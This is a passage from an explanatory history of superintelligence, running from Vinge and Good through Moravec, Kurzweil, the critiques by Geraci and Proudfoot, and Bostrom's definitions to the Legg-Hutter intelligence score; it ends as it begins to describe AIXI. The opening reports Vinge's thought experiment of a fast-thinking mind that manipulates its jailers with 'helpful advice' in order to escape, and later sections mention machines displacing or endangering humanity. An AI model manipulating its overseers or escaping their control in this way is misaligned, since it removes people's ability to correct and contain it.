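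Vinge called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed outside, and would sooner or later offer the jailers "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

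The dog example shows that speed alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence about people, who, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn, build tools and study their own brains. Vinge granted that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. A fast human mind might rewire itself, so weak superhumanity could lead to the strong kind. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge on a mailing list, starting with whether people could understand such minds at all.

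Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected people to build one anyway, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that banned it would only let others build it first. He also had hopes, including immortality and a universe of "benevolent gods", and added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

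He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Even by his own account, the evidence was thin. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain in computing power, while others cited work suggesting the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

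Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by the same dates. As of late 2026, no system clearly surpasses people in virtually all intellectual work, and about four years of the forecast window remain. Vinge was therefore right that superintelligence would not arrive before 2005, but this is weak support for his prediction that it would arrive by 2030, since anyone who expected no superintelligence at all would also have been right about 2005. Vinge's abstract contained a bolder prediction, that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. No superintelligence had appeared by then, though one could reply that the means existed but had not been used.

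Vinge also described what we would see if the singularity were not going to happen. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Computing power has kept growing since then, so the first sign has not appeared.

### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligence"

The usual sources for the views of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, do not support a 2026 press explainer that credits him with the word "superintelligence". In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

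Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in lectures from 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that above a critical level of complexity they can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". Neither this passage nor Ulam's contains the word "superintelligence", though von Neumann may have used it elsewhere.

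Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" stayed in use for decades. Julius Lukasiewicz used it in 1974, and Good was still using it in 1982. In 1993, Vinge used "superintelligence" without defining it, as if readers would understand it, though he did define weak and strong "superhumanity". Bostrom put "superintelligence" in a title and defined it in 1998, so the shift away from Good's term seems to have happened mainly in the 1990s. In 2012, Muehlhauser described even Good's 1970 proposals as being about "machine superintelligence".

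## 1988 to 2012: advocates of machine successors and the first religious readings

Vinge was torn between hope and dread, but from 1988 onward several scientists and inventors argued more confidently that people should want superior machines. They had four reasons, often mixed together: to survive death, to leave heirs better than themselves, to give the universe a purpose and to relieve suffering. Scholars of religion soon noticed that Jews and Christians had hoped for much the same things for over two thousand years.

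### Moravec and Minsky on machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University described, and looked forward to, a future in which artificial descendants had "usurped" the human race. He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and store that culture in brains, libraries and computers. Culture has so far depended on human bodies, but Moravec thought this would end once machines could repair, copy and improve themselves, leaving human DNA "out of a job". He expected machines as complex as people within a century. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review, Leithauser (1989) took Moravec to be asking readers to redraw the tree of life so that its main division was no longer between plants and animals, as Butler had proposed, partly as a joke, in 1863.

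Moravec explains how machines could replace people better than he explains why anyone should welcome it. Calling the machines "children" makes replacement sound like inheritance. But parents accept being outlived by their children because they will die anyway, whereas self-improving machines might displace people who would otherwise have lived and had children of their own.

Moravec also offered people a way to join the machines. He complained that "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence" die with us, since children inherit genes but not memories. In the book he imagined a robot surgeon that opens a patient's skull, measures the top layer of brain cells and writes a program that behaves in the same way. The patient is awake and can press a button to switch between the cells and the program, to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves on to the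 next, until the skull is empty and the program runs the whole mind. Such "uploading" assumes that a person is a pattern of activity that could run on any suitable material.

The button is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the program copies the brain's behaviour exactly, the patient will report that nothing has changed even if something has.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. He concluded that biology could not deliver very long lives and that people would have to replace their organs one by one, and finally their brains. He also thought a human brain would eventually reach the limit of what it could learn, so he wanted a better brain as well as a more durable one.

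He tried to show that the task was manageable. A brain might have a trillion parts, but a million machines that each placed a thousand parts a second could assemble it in about 17 minutes. If a machine could copy itself in a week, there would be a billion of them in 30 weeks. Memory looked even easier. In experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, people never learned more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years adds up to about three billion bits, which fits on a compact disc.

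These sums are correct, but they leave out the difficult parts. Nobody has built the self-copying machine. Landauer's figure covers only what people could recall in tests. That much might fit on a compact disc, but a replacement brain would also need to reproduce how each of trillions of connections affects its neighbours, as Minsky himself said.

Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences and found that at least three quarters of his listeners seemed to think human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and outliving their friends. But his scientist friends said they had enough problems to solve for many centuries. The polls were informal, but they suggest that fewer people wanted endless life than its advocates assumed.

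Minsky answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." His article had proposed a plan to avoid dying, and by the end he presented that plan as a duty to every creature that ever took part in evolution. He wrote that we owe our minds to these creatures, and that our job is to make sure their work does not end in "meaningless waste".

### Kurzweil and his father

Ray Kurzweil, who invented an early reading machine for the blind, became the best-known advocate. His father, Fredric, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. In his 2009 *Rolling Stone* profile, *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner reported that Kurzweil was open about the "deep personal need" behind his work and kept 50 boxes of his father's things. He hoped a computer would one day use them to reconstruct his father. According to the journalist Ashlee Vance, the collection even included utility bills,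 and Kurzweil once said that some of the suffering in the world "can be overcome if we have the right solutions". In 2016 Kurzweil started a project to recreate his father with AI. His daughter Amy describes the project in a book, and Michigan Public (2023) interviewed them both.

Kurzweil also argued from the growth of computing power. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was a student, and he predicted another billionfold increase in the next 25 years, which means a doubling every ten months. He traced the growth back to the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 American census, long before the integrated circuit, and took this as evidence that the growth would outlast any one technology.

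In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview from about 2005, the science-fiction writer Doctorow questioned Kurzweil about how fast computers would lead to copied minds. Kurzweil had suggested in an earlier book that programs could evolve until one modelled a scanned brain correctly. Doctorow objected that evolution needs a test to decide which candidates survive, and nobody knows how to test which of a trillion models is most like a conscious mind. Kurzweil admitted that this was "a sleight of hand", but said that researchers would have realistic models of every brain region in twenty years.

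His reason was that people underestimate exponential growth. The human genome project, he said, finished 2 per cent of its work in the first decade and the other 98 per cent in five years. That is roughly consistent with progress doubling every year, since 2 per cent becomes 64 after five doublings and passes 100 during the sixth. But progress on the genome could be measured because it has a known number of letters, whereas nobody knows what 2 per cent of understanding the brain would be. The twenty years have now passed without the models he promised, although AI has advanced a great deal by other methods. In 2023 Kurzweil said the arrival of large language models was "about right on track".

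Moravec expected machines to push people aside, but Kurzweil thought people would gradually merge with them, starting with tiny robots in the blood that kill germs and later improve memory. He also predicted that by 2049 non-biological thinking would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains. If that ratio held within one merged person, the biological part would provide only about a billionth of the person's thinking capacity. Merging with machines would then differ from being succeeded by them mostly in how gradually it happened.

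### A purpose for the universe

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the universe would eventually collapse and that intelligent life could use the energy of the collapse to compute faster and faster. It could then complete infinitely many calculations in a finite time, much as infinitely many generations of machines fit into two years in the example above. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point and identified it with God. He claimed that it would love us and would therefore bring every dead person back as a simulation.

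In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which made a collapse look much less likely. Even if Tipler had been right about the physics, the computing power from a collapse would not have ensured that the intelligence using it was loving.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had no such confidence that superior minds would be kind. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He called supporters Cosmists, because they see building such minds as a goal on a cosmic scale, and opponents Terrans, because they put the survival of people on Earth first. He expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists and thought building artilects was morally good.

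De Garis shows that the motives for building superintelligence can conflict. Someone who wants to live forever has no reason to build an artilect that might kill them. That risk, even to everyone else, might be acceptable to a person who wants the universe to contain the greatest possible minds. Moravec's description of machines as our children and Kurzweil's of humans merging with machines make it harder to see that a person may have to choose between these goals.

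### Extropians and Singularitarians

Organised groups also took up these ideas. The Extropians, who formed around the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. They were an early part of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to exceed human biological limits. In 1991 one of them, who wrote as Mark Plus, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later meant an activist who tries to bring one about. Kurzweil used it more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

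In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out principles for the activists and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that people could and should work towards. One of his main motives was to relieve suffering. In a 1996 essay, written when he was a teenager, he listed disease, hunger, torture and the number of people who die every day as reasons to hurry.

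The wish to relieve suffering is the easiest of the four motives to defend, but it is the weakest reason to build a superintelligence in particular. A narrow system could help cure malaria without surpassing people at everything. Advocates also have to argue that the worst problems are beyond human ability, or that people would solve them too slowly. Yudkowsky himself soon began to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned from trying to hasten superintelligence to trying to make it safe.

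### Noble and the lost likeness to God

In 1997 the historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* that such hopes were much older than computers. According to Genesis, God made humans in his own likeness, and many Christians believed that Adam's sin had damaged that likeness. Noble wrote that some Christian thinkers began to connect the practical arts with redemption in the ninth century, so inventors could see their work as a way to regain what Adam had lost. The Kirkus review of the book summarises the two early motives as a belief that the end of the world was near and a wish to recover the knowledge of Eden. Columbus, for example, thought the Orinoco flowed from Eden.

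Noble saw AI researchers who talked of immortality and resurrection as the latest in this line, whether they knew it or not. In *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Scialabba contrasted Noble's book with Andrew Dickson White's 1896 history of the "warfare" between science and theology.

Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. In this account, people wanted better tools for ordinary reasons, and in a Christian society they justified them in Christian terms, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. Medieval inventors would have written about God in either case, so more quotations from them cannot settle the matter. Comparing cultures is more useful. China invented printing, gunpowder and the compass without any doctrine of Adam's fall, so the doctrine was not necessary for invention, though it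 might still have influenced which inventions Europeans dreamed of.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower and more detailed claim. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books about robots with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He developed the idea in a book of the same name and in an article, both from 2010. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, named his main sources. The ancient ones include the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters, 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The modern ones are mainly two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil. The parallels he drew were these:

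| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer in a world under evil forces | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| Imminent new world | God will soon establish a perfect kingdom | Intelligent machines will soon create a virtual paradise |
| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, virtual bodies or none |
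| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Powerful computers simulate the dead |
| Guarantee | God's plan | Evolution and the exponential growth of technology |

Some of these parallels are close. Moravec and Kurzweil expected a new kind of existence within decades, and both thought computers might bring back the dead. Other parallels are looser. Ancient apocalyptic writers expected God to judge people and punish the wicked, but the future Kurzweil described includes no damnation. Kurzweil also told Doctorow that the singularity would be "gradual, smooth", which hardly fits a sudden end of the present world. Geraci noted disagreements too. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, wanted to add computers to the human brain, not leave the body behind.

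Geraci also looked for the influence of these ideas among engineers. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. He also surveyed robot hobbyists through robots.net and other sites, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. This figure measures familiarity with the ideas rather than belief in them, and hobbyists who answer a survey may be unusually keen readers.

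Some of his other evidence has the same problem. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Geraci treated it as a sign of growing influence, although most of the contributors thought the singularity was very far off or impossible. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in 2009 on a NASA site with money from Google, is a better example. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, but they may have been drawn by its courses on medicine, energy and finance.

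Geraci used Japan to show that culture matters. In Shinto, an indigenous Japanese religion, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. Shinto priests sometimes welcomed early factory robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the "Buddha-nature". Geraci concluded that Japanese people could accept robots as partners without hoping to escape the body. However, he only compared what writers had said. Asking similar engineers in both countries whether they wanted to upload their minds would have provided strong evidence.

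He also acknowledged that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds, though in hindsight one can see where the wish came from. A theory that works only in hindsight may still be correct, but it is hard to test. The wish may also have other sources, since people would have reasons to dislike death even if they had never heard of the Book of Revelation.

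Not all advocates rejected the comparison with religion. Kurzweil had called his own work a "spiritual quest", and the transhumanist writer Prisco (2010) recommended Geraci's book. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agreed with the writer Matthew Bailey that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views. Other people used the comparison as an insult, as in the slogan "the rapture for nerds".

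### Bringsjord and colleagues on faith

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) distinguished three views of how to support a belief in something momentous that nobody has yet seen, such as the return of Christ or a singularity within a century. Rationalists demand a proof or a strong deductive argument, empiricists demand direct observation, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords found no good argument for the singularity and thought that observation counted against it, because a bright toddler could use language far better than any computer. They concluded that believers in the singularity were fideists, and that fideism might be acceptable in religion but not in engineering.

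The toddler was a fair example in 2011, but computers now converse more fluently than any toddler. The scheme's deeper problem is that it leaves out inference from past evidence. A geologist who estimates the chance of an earthquake from the record of past ones has neither a proof nor a direct observation of the next one, but nobody would call the estimate faith. Forecasts of technology are usually less reliable, but they use the same kind of evidence, so the sensible question is how strong that evidence is.

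In the full version of the paper, published in 2012 with Paul Bello, they attacked the assumption that human-level AI will eventually exist. They argued that this is not certain, because human brains might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, replied that there is no good evidence that brains do this. The objection is also too weak, since people have good evidence for many things that are not certain.

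Vinge also replied, agreeing that nobody could prove the singularity would happen but saying that pure proof is not much use outside mathematics. He recommended imagining several possible futures and watching for signs of each. He thought some of the people involved might have a little blind faith, and that this was fine, because entrepreneurs without it would fail less often but invent less.

### Proudfoot on copies of the dead

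Also in 2012, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued that people who hope for software immortality want much the same thing as people who hope for heaven, and that software may not provide it. Suppose that a computer makes two copies of Fredric Kurzweil, A and B, and runs both at once. If both are Fredric, then A is B. But A and B could hold different conversations in different rooms, so they are two people. Calling only one of them Fredric would be arbitrary, so both must be mere copies. And if A is a mere copy while B exists, it is hard to see how deleting B could turn A into the real Fredric.

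An advocate has several possible replies. Kurzweil told Doctorow that the particles in his brain change within weeks, yet he remains the same person, so a copy that could convince people who knew him would be good enough. But Kurzweil's brain keeps working while its particles are replaced, and this leaves no second person who could also claim to be him. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that strict identity may not matter, and that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who accepts this can be content with a copy, but should stop describing copying as a way to avoid death.

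The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought that Proudfoot was quibbling, since personal identity is vague in any case. He thought continuity was what mattered. On this view, someone might survive the gradual replacement of parts of their body and brain, as in Kurzweil's merger, but would not survive being rebuilt decades after death, so Kurzweil could not bring back his father.

Proudfoot also mentioned terror management theory, a psychological theory that people hold on to certain beliefs to control their fear of death. The theory might explain why belief in the singularity is attractive, but she did not think this showed that the singularity would not happen.

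### What a motive can show

Rejecting a belief only because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler searched the solar system for harmonies that he thought God had put there. This search led him to a correct law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, and to an incorrect theory that the planets' orbits fit around five perfect solids. Kepler had religious reasons for seeking both, but astronomers tell which is correct by observing the planets.

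Each side can also explain the other's beliefs psychologically. Minsky suspected that people who did not want to live for 500 years secretly feared they did not deserve to. If a hidden motive were enough to refute a belief, each side could refute the other without discussing computers.

A believer's motive matters more when the evidence depends on their own judgement. Kurzweil decided which inventions to chart and what counted as progress towards a mind. He expected the singularity in 2045, when he would be about 97, and he co-wrote a book on how to live long enough to benefit from such technology. When Kushner asked Kurzweil whether he could be wrong, Kurzweil checked his numbers and said he could not imagine being "significantly off". It would be worth having someone with no stake in the result redraw the charts.

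Other people expect the same event without finding it comforting. By 1998 Good thought that the machines would probably bring extinction, and Yudkowsky kept expecting superintelligence after he had stopped trusting it to be kind. A wish to escape death cannot explain why they went on believing, though they might have had other motives, such as a liking for dramatic stories.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci noted that no apocalyptic prophecy has come true so far, which is a reason to doubt the latest one. But Moravec and Kurzweil could point to measured improvements in computers, which he thought more promising than a prophet's vision in the night. He added that exponential growth cannot last forever and that the leap from better email software to godlike machines is larger than its advocates admit.

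The measurements also support some parts of the forecast much better than others. Faster computers are direct evidence about what future machines might calculate, but only weak evidence that anyone could scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it, and no evidence that the copy would be the same person. Kurzweil's hope for his father requires even more, because there is no brain left to scan. A program would have to work from letters, photographs and utility bills, which probably leave out much of what Fredric knew and felt.

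## 1998 to 2014: superintelligence defined and measured in theory

Bostrom defined superintelligence in words, first in his 1998 article and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formula that gives any agent a score for intelligence and sets an upper limit on that score.

### What changed in Bostrom's definition

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and gave social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom as examples. The 2014 version, which *AI as IA* quotes, is similar but changes almost every phrase. It covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

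The later definition replaced "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which makes it irrelevant how a machine gets its results. A machine that solved engineering problems by blindly testing billions of designs might not seem smart, but its performance would count.

Bostrom's definition now compared machines with "humans" instead of "the best human brains". Read literally, this lowers the bar a long way, because a machine could diagnose illnesses far better than the average adult and still be worse than a doctor. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the book he wrote of intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). The word "current" stops the bar from rising if people later improve their own brains. But the same sentence requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains", not virtually all of them, so it is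 stricter than the other definition about whom a machine must outperform and looser about in how many domains.

"Practically every field" became "virtually all domains of interest". A field sounds like a profession or an academic subject, whereas a domain can be anything a mind does, such as recognising a face or following a joke. "Of interest" excludes domains nobody cares about, so a machine could meet the definition without being able to find moths by echo, as bats do. But someone has to decide which domains are of interest, and a machine's defenders could exclude whatever it was bad at.

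In 2014, Bostrom also dropped the list of examples. A machine that was brilliant at science but did not know how to talk to people clearly failed the 1998 definition. It would probably fail the 2014 definition too, because most people are interested in conversation, but a critic would have to argue the point.

The biggest change is that the 2014 book allows a superintelligence to be made of many smaller intellects, provided that its performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. Existing companies still don't qualify under the 2014 definition, but now because they don't perform well enough, so a much better company could in principle become a superintelligence.

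### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.

In his 1998 article, Bostrom estimated from the number of nerve cells and connections in a brain that simulating one would take at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The article also gives Moravec's earlier estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, which was based on the retina. Suppose a computer that performed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second ran a simulation of a mathematician. She would think at normal speed if the higher estimate were right. If Moravec's were right, she could think a thousand times faster and finish a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours, as long as the computer could carry out the steps quickly enough one after another.

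The rest of the world would seem slow to her. If a colleague took ten minutes to answer a question, the wait would feel like about a week. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might cope by living in a tiny body or a virtual world.

Wilks raised two objections to this form. The first was that pocket calculators are extremely fast, yet nobody considers them intelligent. The second was that a superfast mind would not help his hands flick through a telephone directory any faster, so he suspected Bostrom of confusing a fast mind with a fast body. Neither objection is very strong. Bostrom was speeding up a mind that could already do everything a person can, and a calculator is not such a mind. And the world would seem slow to a fast mind because its hands would still move at their usual pace.

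Bostrom thought much greater speeds were possible, because electronic components can work about ten million times faster than nerve cells, and signals can travel between components about two million times faster than between nerve cells. These figures don't translate directly into faster thinking, because a brain does a huge number of things at once, and a computer that had to do them one at a time would lose much of its speed advantage.

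The second form is collective superintelligence. If Moravec's estimate is right, the engineers could run a thousand mathematicians at normal speed on the same computer, instead of one at a thousand times normal speed. A thousand would be too few to outperform every existing institution, but a billion might if they were well organised. Groups do best at work that splits into separate parts. Ten thousand translators could translate a library quickly, but they couldn't write one good novel ten thousand times faster than a single author.

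*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do nearly everything a comparable group can, because it can work through the parts of a task in turn and doesn't lose time on meetings. For example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups benefit from having members who know different things and try different approaches, though one fast mind could also try several approaches.

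Nobody knows how much a group gains from more members. In the discussion under the guide, one reader claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader had counted advances in four published lists and blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists can't keep up with each other's results. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each new experiment worth publishing was much harder than the last.

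Both explanations fit a falling count, but they lead to different expectations about machines. Copies of a program that could share memories might avoid most of the trouble human scientists have keeping up with each other. If the remaining discoveries are just harder, sharing memories would help much less.

### Minds that think better

*Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines Bostrom's third form of superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". A mathematician of this kind might immediately see a connection between two distant branches of mathematics that an ordinary mathematician would never notice, even with unlimited time and help. Aquinas's angels and Vinge's "strong superhumanity" are earlier versions of the idea.

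Nobody has met such a mind, so Bostrom argued from cases below the normal human level, starting with other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand extra years, or a thousand companions, would presumably still not discover algebra. If human minds differ from chimpanzee minds in more than speed and numbers, other minds might differ from human ones in the same way.

Part of this gap comes from culture, because a person who grew up alone would not discover algebra either. People needed thousands of years and a lot of writing to develop it. But a chimpanzee brought up by people does not learn algebra as a child at school does, so culture can't be the whole explanation.

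The second case is people who lack one mental ability but are otherwise normal. People with face blindness, for example, may have normal sight and do well at school, yet not recognise their relatives by their faces. Some don't find out until adulthood that other people can do this. If everyone had the condition, nobody would suspect anything was missing. Bostrom proposed that we may all lack other abilities without knowing it, and that a machine could have them.

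This shows that an ability can depend on something more specific than general cleverness, so a mind can lack it without being slow or stupid. It doesn't show that there are useful abilities that humans lack, though it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had them all. People with face blindness can also recognize others by different clues, such as hair, voice and walk. Perhaps people could likewise imitate a missing talent slowly, with pen and paper. A later objection to the concept of superintelligence is based on the claim that they could do this for every talent.

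### What each form can do and what it can build

Because the three forms suit different tasks, Bostrom distinguished between direct reach, which is what a superintelligence can do itself, and indirect reach. A fast mind is best at long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. A collective is best at work that splits into parts, and a quality superintelligence is best at problems that neither of the others can solve.

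Indirect reach is what a superintelligence can achieve by building something else first. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. For example, the mathematician who thinks a thousand times faster could do a century of brain research in five weeks and use what she learned to design a mind of higher quality.

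Wilks found this odd and questioned why more of one form should lead to another if the forms are independent. He pointed out that although processors have become enormously faster, AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and larger capacity, not because of speed as such.

Greater speed leads to better algorithms only through research, which a faster researcher can do but a faster chip can't. Wilks's history therefore doesn't refute Bostrom, although it does suggest that the research might be difficult. Bostrom's argument also works only if the original mind is capable of doing the research. Vinge's dog could think for a thousand years without designing anything. Brain research also needs experiments, and Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. The mathematician's five weeks could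 therefore turn into years of waiting for results.

On Bostrom's argument, if human engineers can build any one of the three forms of superintelligence, then people also have the same indirect reach as superintelligences. People and superintelligences would still differ in what they can do directly and how long the rest would take.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Bostrom described forms of superintelligence without giving a way to measure them. Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this definition into mathematics, they needed an agent, an environment and a goal.

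The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter did not want to explain the goal in words, because that would require the agent to understand language. With rewards, the agent can learn its goal as it goes along, much as a dog that understands few words can learn from treats.

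The score adds up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer program can describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's score.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments.
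- *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist gets full reward in A and none in B or C, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

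| Environment | Shortest program | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist scores slightly more, 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525. The real formula includes infinitely many environments. Because no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

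The score measures learning as well as existing skill. Legg and Hutter argued that someone who solves a hard problem at once is relying on experience, and that someone with unlimited attempts may need only patience. An agent that quickly works out how an environment behaves loses less reward to early mistakes, so it scores higher.

"Quickly" here means in few turns, however long each turn takes. The environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent that thought for a century before each move could do as well as one that answered in a second. A speed superintelligence would therefore score the same as the ordinary mind it was based on, even though Bostrom counted it as superintelligent. The score fits his quality form best. The scale also doesn't mark the human level or the point where superintelligence begins. A Google DeepMind group that included Legg and Hutter later set its threshold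 for superintelligence by comparison with teams of experts.

### The choice of programming language

The example depends on an unstated choice of programming language. A program can be shorter in one language than in another, just as a recipe is shorter if the cook's language has a word for "sauté". The formula uses the language of a "reference machine", which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

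Suppose the program that describes environment B is 100 on another reference machine, instead of 10. The values of *K* are now 1, 3 and 3, and the weights are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. One extra bit in one program has reversed the ranking, although the agents and environments behave exactly as before.

Mathematicians usually worry little about this choice, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. The interpreter has a fixed length, so changing machines can lengthen a program by at most that amount. This difference matters little when the weights are starting guesses, because enough data can correct a bad guess. In the Legg-Hutter score, though, the weights are never corrected. An interpreter 100 bits long can change an environment's weight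 by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that AIXI, which is supposed to score highest, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the score uses a different machine from the one used to define AIXI.

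A simplified example illustrates how this is possible. Suppose almost all the short programs in one language describe worlds with two buttons. Pressing the left button gives a reward each time, and pressing the right button even once ends all rewards for good. A device that only presses the left button will score close to the maximum without learning anything. Now suppose an AIXI is defined with another language, whose short programs describe worlds where only the right button gives rewards. In the first language's worlds, it will press the right button first and get almost nothing. Both languages can describe every computable environment, so the formula allows either.

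Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and most pairs of agents might rank the same way under ordinary programming languages. But ruling out the contrived languages requires a definition of a "natural" reference machine, and researchers have long looked for one without agreeing on an answer.

Another option is to choose a language in which environments resembling the human world have short programs. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a softer alternative to excluding tasks that people don't care about. The choice of language would then serve the same purpose as "of interest" in Bostrom's definition, and would again depend on someone's judgement.

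Some critics doubt that simple environments should get more weight. Legg and Hutter justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Suppose that a third of the patients in a drug trial drop out. The simplest hypothesis may be that the drug worked as well for them as for everyone else, but they may have left because they felt worse. The remaining data fit both hypotheses, and a doctor who preferred the first only because it was simpler could harm people.

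Any usable score has to favour some environments over others. Equal weights can't add up to 1 when there are infinitely many environments, and in finite versions of the problem the "no free lunch" theorems imply that every agent does equally well on average. Simplicity is at least a general rule for choosing which environments to favour, but the need for unequal weights doesn't show that these particular weights measure intelligence.

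### AIXI at the top of the scale

Hutter defined AIXI several years before the score existed. Once someone has fixed a reference machine, AIXI is the agent with the highest score on it. It works as follows:

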